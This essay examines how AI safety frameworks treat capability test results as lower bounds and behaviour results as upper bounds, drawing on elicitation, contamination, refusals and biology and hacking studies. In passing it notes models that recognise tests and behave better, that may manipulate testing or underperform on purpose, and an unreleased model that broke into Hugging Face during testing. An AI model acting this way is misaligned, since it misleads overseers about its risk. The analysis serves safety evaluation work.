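# Asymmetric burdens of proof for capability and behaviour evidence in AI safety frameworks

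## What capability tests and behaviour tests are asked to prove

Companies that build large AI models test them for danger before release, and sometimes during training. Some tests check what a model can do, such as whether it can coach a beginner through making a biological weapon or break into a well-defended network without help. Others check how it tends to behave, such as whether it leaves a file alone after a user has told it to. The company uses the results to decide which protections the model needs, from filters on dangerous requests to tighter security against theft of the model. In extreme cases, it may stop building the model.

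Many evaluators treat a model's capability test results as the least it can do, and its behaviour test results as the best behaviour they can expect from it.

A **capability evaluation** tests what a model can do when it, or the person using it, tries. Similarly, a high jumper who clears 1.80 metres can jump at least that high and may be able to jump higher, so 1.80 metres is a lower bound on her ability.

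A **propensity evaluation** tests what a model tends to do when it has a choice, such as whether it respects a restriction. The model is like a driver who could speed but doesn't while an examiner is in the passenger seat. This is probably the most careful driving he will do all year, so his record that afternoon is an upper bound on his usual care, meaning that he is usually at most that careful.

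Capability tests and behaviour tests go wrong in different ways. A capability result depends on how much effort the testers put into elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability through prompting, tools, repeated attempts or further training. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test drew out and what more effort would draw out. Refusals are a particular problem, because a model trained to refuse questions about weapons will score badly on them whatever it knows. Testers often avoid this by using a helpful-only model, a version without the refusal training. Behaviour tests can mislead because of evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is, or may be, in a test. A model that recognises this may behave better than it would elsewhere.

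### How a threshold framework works

Many of the leading developers have published a safety framework, a document that ties test results to protections. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve of these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found capability thresholds in nine. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards.

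OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) first identifies a way a model could lead to severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It then sets a level of capability for that danger. For example, a model reaches the High level for biological weapons when it gives someone with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered.

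Next, OpenAI runs automated tests, with the scores that will count as a warning set in advance. If the results leave doubt, it can order slower work, such as laboratory studies or probing by human experts. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, then either decides whether the model has crossed the threshold or asks for more research. OpenAI promises not to release a model at High until its safeguards have reduced the risk of severe harm far enough.

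Capability tests measure stand-ins for the real danger, which is that a novice could build a weapon with a model's help. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an industry guide, describes the common ones. The simplest method is to compare a new model with an older one that the company already judged safe. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology questions, it is probably safe too. A more searching method is to check whether the model can supply a skill that experts think novices are held back by lacking, such as practical laboratory work. Testers can also simulate a large part of an attack, give the model to some novices and not to others, and measure how much more often the first group succeeds. With each method, the reassuring result is that the model, or the person using it, failed at something.

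Because the stand-ins are rough and models keep improving between tests, developers try to act early. The safety margin, or buffer, is the distance they keep between the result that triggers action and the level they believe to be dangerous. Ruling out a threshold means showing with enough confidence that a model has not reached it. A developer that can't do this may use precautionary classification, which means treating the model as over the threshold without proof that it crossed. In February, Anthropic (2026), the company behind the Claude models, wrote that confidently ruling out one of its thresholds for automated AI research was "becoming increasingly difficult".

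### The four main frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the oldest of the four, dating from September 2023. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still the newest version that Anthropic (2026) listed on 2 December. The policy sets thresholds for help with known chemical and biological weapons, help with novel ones, sabotage by misaligned AI systems (systems whose goals differ from their developers'), and the automation of research. For each threshold, Anthropic states its own plans and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do. It does not promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations if other developers don't. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report with its evidence on what its models can do and how they behave.

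OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework to Version 2 on 15 April 2025. The framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It has two capability levels, High and Critical. Critical is the higher level and covers abilities that could create a kind of threat with no ready precedent. A model at that level needs safeguards even during development. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had announced on 18 August that the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. Two weeks later, OpenAI placed its Astra model at Critical for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*, the first time it had placed a model at that level.

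Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 17 April 2026, calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Each is defined as the minimal set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by some foreseeable path. This version added a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels, for risks that are significant but not yet severe. Google DeepMind also sets "alert thresholds", which are meant to be reached before a model gets to a critical level, with a safety buffer between the two. When a model reaches a critical level, the company prepares a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

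The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is tied to a law, the EU AI Act, and its commitments apply to the companies that sign it. Measure 4.1, which METR quotes, requires signatories to define measurable tiers for each large-scale risk they identify, including at least one tier above anything the model has reached. Signatories must define the tiers in terms of capabilities and may also include propensities. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices line up with the Code and with a similar law in California.

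Company frameworks are similarly uneven. Capability tests mostly determine whether a developer needs to argue that its model is safe, and behaviour evidence tends to come in later, as part of that argument, once the model is capable enough to be dangerous. Anthropic expects the argument against sabotage to "rely heavily on capability limitations" at first. As the risk gets harder to rule out, it expects developers to add other support, including evidence that their models lack the propensity to deceive, manipulate or sabotage users. Google DeepMind likewise allows that a model at its tracked level for misalignment may be acceptable if it is very unlikely to have the propensities that the harm would require.

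### Who must prove it, and how well

Lawyers distinguish the burden of proof, which determines who must produce the evidence, from the standard of proof, which determines how strong that evidence must be. Talk of "proof" often conflates the two. In an English or American criminal trial, the prosecution carries the burden and must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Someone suing a neighbour over a fence also carries the burden, but she only has to show that her version is more likely than not.

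Anthropic sets both in one phrase when it recommends that a frontier developer "should make a strong argument" that catastrophe will not follow. The developer has to argue, and the argument has to be strong. A company can also shift the burden by changing its procedure. According to the changelog in version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company stopped relying on tests specified in advance in October 2024 and began to require an affirmative case that its models were sufficiently far from the thresholds. After that, the mere absence of an alarm was no longer enough. (Whether a developer should be the one making the case, and to whom, is a dispute of its own.)

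The asymmetry between capability and behaviour evidence lies mostly in the standard of proof. The same testers usually produce both worrying and comforting results, but they accept a worrying result more or less as it stands and a comforting one only after questioning it closely.

AI safety frameworks set asymmetric burdens of proof to reduce misses, where a dangerous model is treated as safe, while accepting more false alarms, where a safe model is treated as dangerous. OpenAI had a miss in 2026, when one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. Constantin reported that OpenAI had no monitoring running on that model because, according to its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI has since made a new kind of monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, which adds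 roughly 20% to the computing they need. If a monitored model would never have done any harm, that extra computing is the result of a false alarm.

### The asymmetry, stated exactly

Let *C* be a model's true capability, meaning the most that anyone likely to use it could get out of it, and let *c* be the capability that testers measured. Let *R* be its true reliability, the share of occasions in real use on which it behaves as it should, and let *r* be the share in the test. The two readings are then:

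- true capability is at least the measured capability: *C* ≥ *c*
- true reliability is at most the measured reliability: *R* ≤ *r*

The difference *C* − *c* is the elicitation gap, and the capability reading amounts to the claim that this gap is never negative.

Suppose a model completes 12 of 40 hacking tasks and, in a separate test, keeps to its restrictions in 990 of 1,000 trials. An evaluator who treats the first result as a minimum and the second as a maximum concludes that the model can complete at least 12 of the tasks, perhaps 20 with better tools, and that it will break its restrictions at least 1% of the time in real use. In a small test, either conclusion can be wrong by chance, since a model can guess correctly or break its restrictions unusually often in one batch of trials. The two readings concern systematic error, with capability tests understating what a model can do and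 behaviour tests overstating how well it will keep to its restrictions.

OpenAI has adopted the capability half almost word for word. It regards any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because elicitation techniques keep improving. Anthropic comes close to the behaviour half. It expects to be able to argue that its systems will not commit sabotage, but declines to guarantee it because the technology "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing".

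A capability result is read as a lower bound on capability, and a behaviour result as an upper bound on reliability. Danger rises with capability and falls with reliability, so both readings push the estimate of danger upward. This is easier to see when the behaviour result is stated as a rate of misbehaviour, 1 − *R*. The true rate is then at least the measured rate, so both results are lower bounds on quantities that increase danger.

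| | Good news | Bad news |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability** | The model fails a dangerous task. *It might still manage it with more effort.* | The model completes the task. *It can do at least this much.* |
| **Behaviour** | The model respects a restriction. *It might not do so outside the test.* | The model breaks the restriction. *It will do so at least this often in use.* |

In both rows, the evaluator accepts evidence of danger and discounts evidence of safety. When developers publish doubts about their own work, they also tend to worry that they have underestimated the danger. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes and that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes, either of which would mean that the models are more dangerous than they looked.

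Whether this is a sensible way to read evidence depends on whether tests actually understate what models can do and overstate how well they behave. It also depends on whether these readings are worth acting on, given the consequences of false alarms and misses.

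## When a capability result is a lower bound

Suppose a model breaks into a test server once in fifty tries. That success proves the model can do it. Mathematicians call this an existence proof, because one example is enough to show that something exists. The forty-nine failures prove much less, since each shows only that one attempt, with one prompt and one set of tools, didn't work.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) made an early version of this argument about AI testing in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. They wrote that when a model completes a task, "we know for certain the AI system can do at least this much". They didn't think failures could set a ceiling in the same way, because nobody has a principled method for telling whether a test has drawn out all of a model's ability. One of their examples is a hacking benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo exploited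 5% of the flaws of a common type. That score was a valid lower bound, but it was far below what the model could do. With better tools from a project called Naptime, the same model later exploited 71% of the flaws on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

### Possible once, or possible often

"At least this much" can be a claim about what a model can do or about how often it succeeds. The first is a logical lower bound. If a model has done something once, it can do it, and an evaluator needs no statistics to show that. The second is a statistical lower bound on the model's success rate on tasks of that kind. It is the bottom of a confidence interval, the range of success rates that fit the test results reasonably well. In the earlier example, the model completed 12 of 40 hacking tasks, or 30%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 18% to 45%. It would probably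 complete at least 18% of similar tasks, but the test doesn't support "at least 30%".

A model can be capable of a task and still rarely succeed at it. One success in 100 attempts shows that the ability exists, but the true success rate could be as low as 0.03%. The security company Irregular tested OpenAI's Astra model on ten long hacking scenarios. Astra solved nine of them at least once, and its average success rate was 59%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

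How much a rare success matters depends on whether the user can recognise it. If a model succeeds 1% of the time, 300 independent attempts have about a 95% chance of producing at least one success. This is useful to a hacker, who can run each attack and see whether it works, but much less useful to a beginner in biology. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a benchmark of written plans for a routine genetic-engineering technique, found that failed plans usually read well and that only someone who already knows what the experiment requires can see the mistakes. If three of 300 such plans were sound, a beginner would have no easy way to identify them.

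### Successes the model didn't earn

A success is evidence of an ability only if the model used that ability to get it. Lucky guesses are the simplest example of success without the ability. On a test with four options per question, a model that knows half the answers and guesses the rest will score about 62.5%. Test design can remove most of the effect of guessing. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, has a set of virology questions on which a response earns credit only if it picks every true statement and no false ones from a list of four to ten.

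Contamination is harder to get rid of. It happens when a model's training data contain the test questions, or something close enough that the model can remember an answer instead of working it out. ExploitBench, for example, uses 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. For each one, the model gets a description of the bug and the code that fixed it, and the scoring pools its progress over five attempts. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tried. OpenAI warned that contamination might have inflated this result. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that instead.

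To check whether memory explained the result, OpenAI built a new set from 20 serious flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Memory can't explain those two, so the ability is real, even if the 100% overstated it. The break-in that used the remembered flaw was also real, and the flaw would be just as useful to a criminal attacking out-of-date software whether the model had discovered it or recalled it. But that break-in isn't evidence that Astra can break into software whose makers have fixed every published flaw.

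Answers can also leak through a test's own files. In a biology test that OpenAI is retiring, the model had to pick out working proteins from groups of five, without being told that each group contained exactly one. Some intermediate versions of the model inferred this from a variable name containing "single_true". Astra scored 0% anyway, but on another test a similar hint could help a model pass by guessing.

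Evaluators have some defences against inflated scores. The ExploitGym benchmark counts a success only if an AI judge confirms that the model used the intended flaw and not a shortcut. OpenAI also has an internal test with 22 hacking challenges, all but one built around flaws that were not yet public. Astra solved ten and GPT-5.6 Sol solved one. An evaluator can treat that result as a minimum with some confidence, although with only 22 tasks the statistical lower bound on Astra's success rate is about 27%, well below its score of 45.5%.

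### Written questions and laboratory work

A model can get a perfect score on a test and still lack the dangerous ability, if the test measures something easier. Astra answered 55.78% of SecureBio's virology questions correctly, while 36 virologists averaged 22.1%. (OpenAI's refusal-adjusted score is higher, but it counts refusals as correct and so can't serve as a lower bound.) The 55.78% is sound evidence of Astra's knowledge of virology, but OpenAI's threshold is about whether a beginner could make a weapon with the model's help, which takes more than knowledge. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives another model's results on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, describes the test as a measure of knowledge rather than of the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish.

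The extra ability a person gains from AI, which researchers call "uplift", can be large on written and computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on biology problems, some with access to large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) and some with only the internet. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores.

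In real laboratories, the effect has been much harder to find. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares the published studies, lists a 2025 Anthropic trial that had eight participants and found no evidence of uplift. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which ten employees who had never done laboratory work attempted a common three-day procedure with harmless bacteria. At the first attempt, three of the five with AI succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. This is weak evidence of uplift, because chance would give the AI group a lead that large about a quarter of the time even if AI made no difference. Staff also helped participants who got stuck.

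The largest trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), took place in the summer of 2025. It randomly assigned 153 novices to two groups: 77 could use the internet and AI models with their safety classifiers switched off, and 76 could use only the internet. For eight weeks, the novices worked alone in a Massachusetts laboratory on five tasks that together represent the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff assessed their work without knowing which group they were in. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), and five without it (6.6%).

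The existence-proof argument doesn't work for uplift. Four novices completed the core tasks with AI, which proves that it can be done, but five completed them without AI, so no single success shows that AI made the difference. Uplift is a difference between groups, so the only lower bound is the statistical one. Pooling results from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The bottom of that interval would mean that AI made novices about a quarter less likely to succeed. The top is just below 2.63, the bottom of the range that Zhang and colleagues found for written and computer-based tasks. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different people and tasks, though the models were of the same generation.

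Many experts had expected AI to help more than it did. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) and 47 experts in biosecurity and virology to predict the trial's results before they were out. The forecasts were 27% completion with AI and 12% without. In an account published by METR (2026), one of the trial's senior authors concluded that the risk was lower than most experts had thought from benchmark results alone.

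AI may still have helped participants in the trial. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and because so few people finished in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. According to the METR account, such a trial also measures the model and its user together, and many of these users were still learning. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work for the model.

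The models also made mistakes that newer ones may not make. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examines the participants' conversations and notebooks for one of the core tasks. Of the 56 people in the AI group whom the original analysis had counted as choosing the right materials, only 29 went into the laboratory with a plan that could work, and 12 of those succeeded. So the failures came partly from bad advice from the models, not only from poor laboratory technique. According to the paper, 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues more generally that biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on inexperience as a safeguard, since the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills.

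Newer models still fail many tasks about laboratory work, though. On *BenchBench-Cloning*, Astra scored 30.6% overall, and 14 of the 50 tasks that asked for a full laboratory protocol remained unsolved after ten attempts each. Few of the failures came from missing the basic knowledge that written exams mostly test. Although the 2025 trial doesn't put an upper limit on what the models of 2026 can do, we can't infer from a high exam score that novices will reach any minimum level of success in a laboratory.

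### Targets that are easier than real ones

In cybersecurity, testers can often use the real target instead of a stand-in, but they may unintentionally make it easier to attack. Experts at OpenAI asked Astra to find unknown flaws in a widely used browser and turn them into a working attack. They gave it the source code, standard research tools and up to 64 helper agents, but no hints. Astra succeeded after 29 hours. The experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some of the protections in the official public release. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to that release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours.

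If OpenAI had stopped after 29 hours, it could only have guessed, correctly, that Astra can break into this browser. After 41 hours, it had confirmed this and could use the result in rating the model Critical for cybersecurity.

Such guesses can also be wrong. Irregular tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest tier. OpenAI's own team got Astra to produce a working attack on a hardened operating system within 12 hours, so the two groups probably chose different targets or meant different things by "hardened". On Irregular's shorter exercises, Astra's average success rate was 100% both for finding and exploiting flaws and for simulated attacks on networks, but only 52% for evasion, a weakness that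 a test with no defenders to evade would have missed.

In the 2025 laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues made the task easier than a real attacker's by supplying a working laboratory and most of the materials. They also made it harder by barring participants from asking other people for help or studying at home. It isn't clear which of these differences matters more.

### When inflation outweighs the elicitation gap

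All of this fits into one line of arithmetic. Let *C* be the model's true capability and *c* its measured score, as before. Let *g* be the elicitation gap, and let *i* be inflation, meaning everything that lifts the score above what the model's ability would earn, such as remembered answers, lucky guesses and softened targets. Then:

*c* = *C* − *g* + *i*

With no inflation, *C* − *c* is simply the elicitation gap, and the score is always a lower bound. With inflation, *C* − *c* equals *g* − *i*. The score is then a lower bound only when inflation is no larger than the gap. Take a model that could truly complete 60 out of 100 tasks:

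| Elicitation gap | Inflation | Measured score | Is it a lower bound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 40 | Yes |
| 20 | 15 | 55 | Yes |
| 5 | 15 | 70 | No |

With inflation fixed at 15, cutting the gap from 20 to 5 turns a safe lower bound into an overstatement. As developers get better at drawing out a model's full ability, they have less room for errors that inflate the result, so they also need cleaner tests.

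No model can complete more than 100% of a benchmark's tasks, so a perfect score is a lower bound only if the model's true capability is also 100%. OpenAI introduces its capability results for Astra by saying that "evaluations represent a lower bound on potential capabilities", but later says that the ExploitBench score may be inflated. If it is, the general statement is wrong for that benchmark, though it may still be right for most of the others.

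Evaluators can't observe the elicitation gap *g* or the score inflation *i* directly, but they can estimate both. Suppose a model scores 80% on an old benchmark and 65% on a fresh one of equal difficulty. The old score was then inflated by roughly 15 points. If better tools lift the fresh score to 72%, the elicitation gap was at least 7 points. The model's true capability may still be above 80%, but so far the evaluators have evidence only for 72%.

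The arithmetic needs a common scale, and the biology results don't have one. No correction will turn a percentage of virology questions into a percentage of novices who succeed in a laboratory. A careful evaluator can only state what each result is a lower bound on:

| Result | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Browser attack on the official release | A well-equipped user can get a working attack on that browser from Astra |
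| 100% on ExploitBench | Astra can attack software that still has known flaws; the score sets no minimum for new ones |
| 55.78% on virology questions | Astra can answer at least about half of similar questions |
| 4.16 times the accuracy, in Zhang and colleagues | Novices with AI are at least 2.63 times as accurate on such written and computer-based tasks |
| 1.42 times the success, in Hong and colleagues | No minimum uplift, since the interval includes no effect |

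The browser attack is the strongest case for treating a result as a lower bound. The target was real, the flaws were previously unknown, and anyone with access to the attack could check that it worked. Hacking is well suited to this kind of proof because testers can attack real software in a closed laboratory and then report the flaws to its maker. Nobody can responsibly ask a beginner to make a real biological weapon, so even the best result in biology is a lower bound on performance at a substitute task.

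## How hard evaluators must try before a failure counts

A failed test is reassuring only if a model that had the ability would probably have passed. Suppose testers start out thinking that a model is as likely as not to be able to carry out a certain attack, and that a model without the ability always fails the test. Let *d* be the chance that the test brings out the ability in a model that has it. After a failure, Bayes' rule (the standard way to update a probability on new evidence) puts the chance that the model has the ability anyway at:

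(1 − *d*) / (2 − *d*)

If testers think there is a 50% chance that a model has an ability, and it fails a quick test that had a 20% chance of bringing the ability out, the probability falls only to 44%. Failing a thorough test with a 90% chance of bringing it out lowers the probability to 9%. Testers rarely know how likely a test is to bring out an ability, but better elicitation makes it more likely, so a failure is stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability when they have tried harder.

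*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report what AI can do, applies this to published results. If a paper reports that a model can't do something but omits how the researchers elicited its abilities, the claim is only about the set-up they tested.

### Ways of trying harder

The easiest way to improve a model's performance is to change the prompt. Testers can ask it to reason step by step before answering (chain-of-thought prompting) or to split a long task into parts. They can also read its failed attempts and rewrite any instructions it misunderstood.

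For tasks that require action as well as answers, a model also needs tools, such as a command line or access to the internet. Testers connect the model to these tools through a scaffold, software that passes on its commands, returns the results and lets it revise its work. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, also lists set-ups in which several copies of a model criticise each other's work. Its checklist also covers basics such as finding and fixing egregious failures, because a broken tool can make a capable model appear incapable.

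Repeated attempts help with tasks that a model can do only occasionally. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 46% chance of at least one success in 12 independent attempts and a 92% chance in 50. Testers can also have the model write many answers and keep the best one, a method called best-of-N.

Long tasks need a large enough token budget. Tokens are the small pieces of text that models read and write, and many tests cap how many a model may use. A model that reaches the cap halfway through a task fails it, however capable it is.

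Fine-tuning goes further and changes the model itself through more training, for instance on using tools. Helpful-only models also differ from the released model, sometimes in more than their refusals. When OpenAI tested Astra on predicting how mutations change the activity of a human protein, the main model scored 0.40 and a helpful-only version 0.35, on a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction. On another biology test, the helpful-only version scored slightly higher, 0.45 against 0.42. These differences may be noise, but they are a reason to test both versions and use the higher score, as OpenAI did on the protein test.

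### How much the extra effort adds

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to compare these methods on one scale in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They reviewed published results on tools, prompting, scaffolds, ways of choosing among answers, and fine-tuning on newly generated data. For each method, they estimated how much more computing power would have been needed in training to get the same improvement. Most of the methods were worth more than a fivefold increase, and some more than a twentyfold one. A tester who leaves out a method worth more than a fivefold increase is, in effect, testing a model trained with less than a fifth of the computing power.

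Davidson and colleagues didn't run their own experiments, and the models they covered are now several generations old. But other early evidence supports their conclusion. GPT-4 Turbo's large improvement with the Naptime tools is an extreme case. *Frontier Lag* also cites a 2024 METR finding that, on certain autonomous tasks, differences in elicitation mattered much more than differences between model versions.

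More recent evidence comes from *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, by AI Security Institute researchers McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026). It draws on results from 12 models and seven benchmarks, covering software engineering, mathematics, medicine, expert knowledge and hacking. The researchers raised the token budgets on the five main benchmarks to roughly ten to a thousand times the usual level. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many fields, a model could use 5 million tokens per attempt instead of the typical 64,000. Whenever its working memory began to fill up, the model summarised its progress and carried on from the summary. It could also submit up to 999 answers.

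Larger budgets substantially improved results on FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam, TerminalBench (which tests work at a command line) and the hacking benchmarks. Results on other benchmarks improved less. Allowing resubmission improved results on all five main benchmarks. McFadyen and colleagues kept their methods simple and didn't tailor them to each benchmark, so a determined tester could probably get better results.

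Newer models usually gained more from large budgets than older ones did, solving harder tasks more reliably. A budget that was adequate for last year's model can therefore be too small for this year's on the same test. Developers that clear a new model by comparing it with an older one could miss a real advance if testers run both on a small budget.

More effort can also inflate a score. In half of the runs on the main benchmarks, McFadyen and colleagues told the model whether each answer was right. This feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro, a software benchmark. The researchers had removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Almost any model could pass a multiple-choice test if it had 999 tries and was told after each failure that it was wrong. A hacker could realistically get such feedback, but a beginner in biology usually could not.

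Refusals can also hide what a model is able to do. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) estimates how much they hide in two families of models that anyone can download, Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5. It measures dangerous ability by multiplying how often a model responds to dangerous questions by how well it answers harmless questions used as a proxy. The difference in this measure between versions with and without safeguards was greater for larger models. The measure may overstate the danger if models are worse at the dangerous questions than at the harmless ones, and two families are too few to establish a general pattern. But if the pattern holds, testing only the safeguarded version will underestimate dangerous ability by more as models grow.

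### Counting refusals as correct answers

OpenAI's biology tests of Astra show how much results can depend on refusals. The company's Preparedness Framework calls for testing a version of the model with a "negligible rate of safety-based refusals". OpenAI reported results from a helpful-only model for Critical, the higher of its two biology thresholds. For High, the lower threshold, it ran four tests on a model that still refused some questions, and then adjusted the scores.

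All four tests cover laboratory skills. The first uses SecureBio's virology questions. In ProtocolQA Open-Ended, the model reads a published laboratory procedure that contains a serious mistake, sees the result, and has to explain how to fix it. TroubleshootingBench is similar but uses unpublished procedures that experts wrote down from their own work. The last test has 60 multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing the work or by knowing someone who has. OpenAI made these questions with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific and never published them.

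OpenAI based each test's threshold on expert performance. For three tests, it chose the score that about one expert in five would beat. For the tacit-knowledge test, it used a baseline of 80% built from the experts' most common answers.

OpenAI gives each score twice, first as it came out and then with every refusal counted as a correct answer. SecureBio handles refusals differently and leaves the refused questions out. Applying its method to OpenAI's figures, on the assumption that no refused question had earned credit, gives the fourth column:

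| Test | Threshold | Original score | Refusals left out | Refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology (322 questions) | 31% | 55.78% | 60.2% | 63.11% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended (108) | 54% | 41.36% | 43.1% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge (60) | 80% | 63.33% | 86.4% | 90.00% |
| TroubleshootingBench (156) | 36.4% | 48.44% | 57.0% | 63.46% |

Astra is above two of the four thresholds with its original scores, and above three when refusals are counted as correct. As a precaution, OpenAI treated Astra as High.

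The whole difference comes from the tacit-knowledge test, where the percentages correspond to 38 correct answers, 6 wrong ones and 16 refusals. Astra needed 48 correct answers to reach 80%. Counting all 16 refusals as correct would raise its total to 54, or 90%. This adjusted score is an upper bound because Astra might have got some of those questions wrong.

Astra would have needed 10 of the 16 refused questions right to reach the threshold. Guessing at random would add about 4, for a total of 42, or 70%. If it did as well on the refused questions as on the others, it would get about 14 of them right and finish at 86%. So Astra probably had the knowledge to pass, though the questions it refused may have been harder than the rest.

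The adjusted score overstates Astra's ability whenever it refused a question that it would have got wrong. A model that knew no biology could score 100% by refusing every question. Comparing models on this score is also risky, because Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some of these tests. OpenAI attributes the very large jumps in some adjusted scores mostly to safety training, not to greater ability. Under this method, making a model more cautious can push it over a capability threshold.

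The method is more informative when the adjusted score stays below the threshold, as it did on ProtocolQA Open-Ended. Even if Astra had correctly answered every question it refused, it would have scored only 45.37%, well short of the 54% threshold, so refusals can't explain that failure.

Weak elicitation could still make the adjusted score understate Astra's ability. The score is an upper bound only on what Astra would have scored in the same test without refusing. A better prompt or more attempts might have corrected some of the six wrong answers on tacit knowledge. In the earlier equation, *c* = *C* − *g* + *i*, the adjustment removes the part of the elicitation gap *g* that comes from refusals and may add some inflation *i*. The remaining gap may be larger or smaller than the inflation, so the score alone doesn't show whether 90% is above or below Astra's true ability on such questions.

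A helpful-only model could have answered the 16 refused questions, giving OpenAI a measurement instead of an assumption. OpenAI might not have learned much more from it, though. The company is considering retiring both this test and TroubleshootingBench because models may now be close to the highest scores the tests can usefully measure.

### What the frameworks and the EU Code require

Under its framework, OpenAI wants tests to come close to showing everything that the attackers it has in mind could get out of the model. Testers should avoid refusals and use the model's most capable settings and the best scaffolds available at the time. If OpenAI plans to release the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), testers should also fine-tune it, since attackers could then do the same.

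The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included a rule about using 1% of compute for elicitation. In October 2024, the company replaced this rule with a promise to match the efforts it expected from potential adversaries, because specific methods can go out of date as research advances.

When Anthropic announced that change, it admitted that some of its tests had "lacked some basic elicitation techniques", such as best-of-N and chain-of-thought prompting. It thought there was a low risk that it had seriously underestimated its models, and promised to track such gaps in future. That judgement may have been right if its models were far below the thresholds, but these techniques are among the simplest in the field, and Davidson and colleagues had reviewed methods of this kind a year earlier. Anthropic had also finished one round of tests three days late so that its staff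 could improve their elicitation. It responded by lengthening the interval between rounds from three months to six, to avoid rushed work.

Version 2.2 of the policy, which took effect in May 2025, was more detailed. Anthropic had to show that researchers with enough resources to stand in for realistic attackers couldn't get sufficiently useful results from the model. The company had to assume that attackers might steal the model or get around its refusals, so it had to test the model without its safety training. At a minimum, it had to fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse as little as possible.

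Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the main text of version 3.4 has no comparable rule. Anthropic promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case that its models are dangerous, and to publish what it finds. Outsiders can no longer hold the company to a stated minimum, though it may well be testing as hard as before.

Google DeepMind also gives itself considerable discretion. It aims to use "appropriate" scaffolds and computing power, so that its tests cover the systems people are likely to build with the model. It acknowledges that others may try much harder than it does to draw out dangerous abilities, and concludes that its tests should be conservative. It makes an exception for automated AI research, where it doesn't expect any outside group to try much harder than it does. There, it can also look at how much its models are speeding up its own work.

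The EU rules are the most specific of those now in force. Under the safety and security chapter of the EU Code, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), signatories must use elicitation that is at least "state of the art", which the chapter defines as going beyond best practice. They must at least match the elicitation abilities of relevant attackers and the tools and scaffolds that the model will have in ordinary use. They must also minimise the risk that the model underperforms on purpose. The Code's definition of elicitation covers tendencies as well as abilities, so testers must actively try to bring out bad behaviour.

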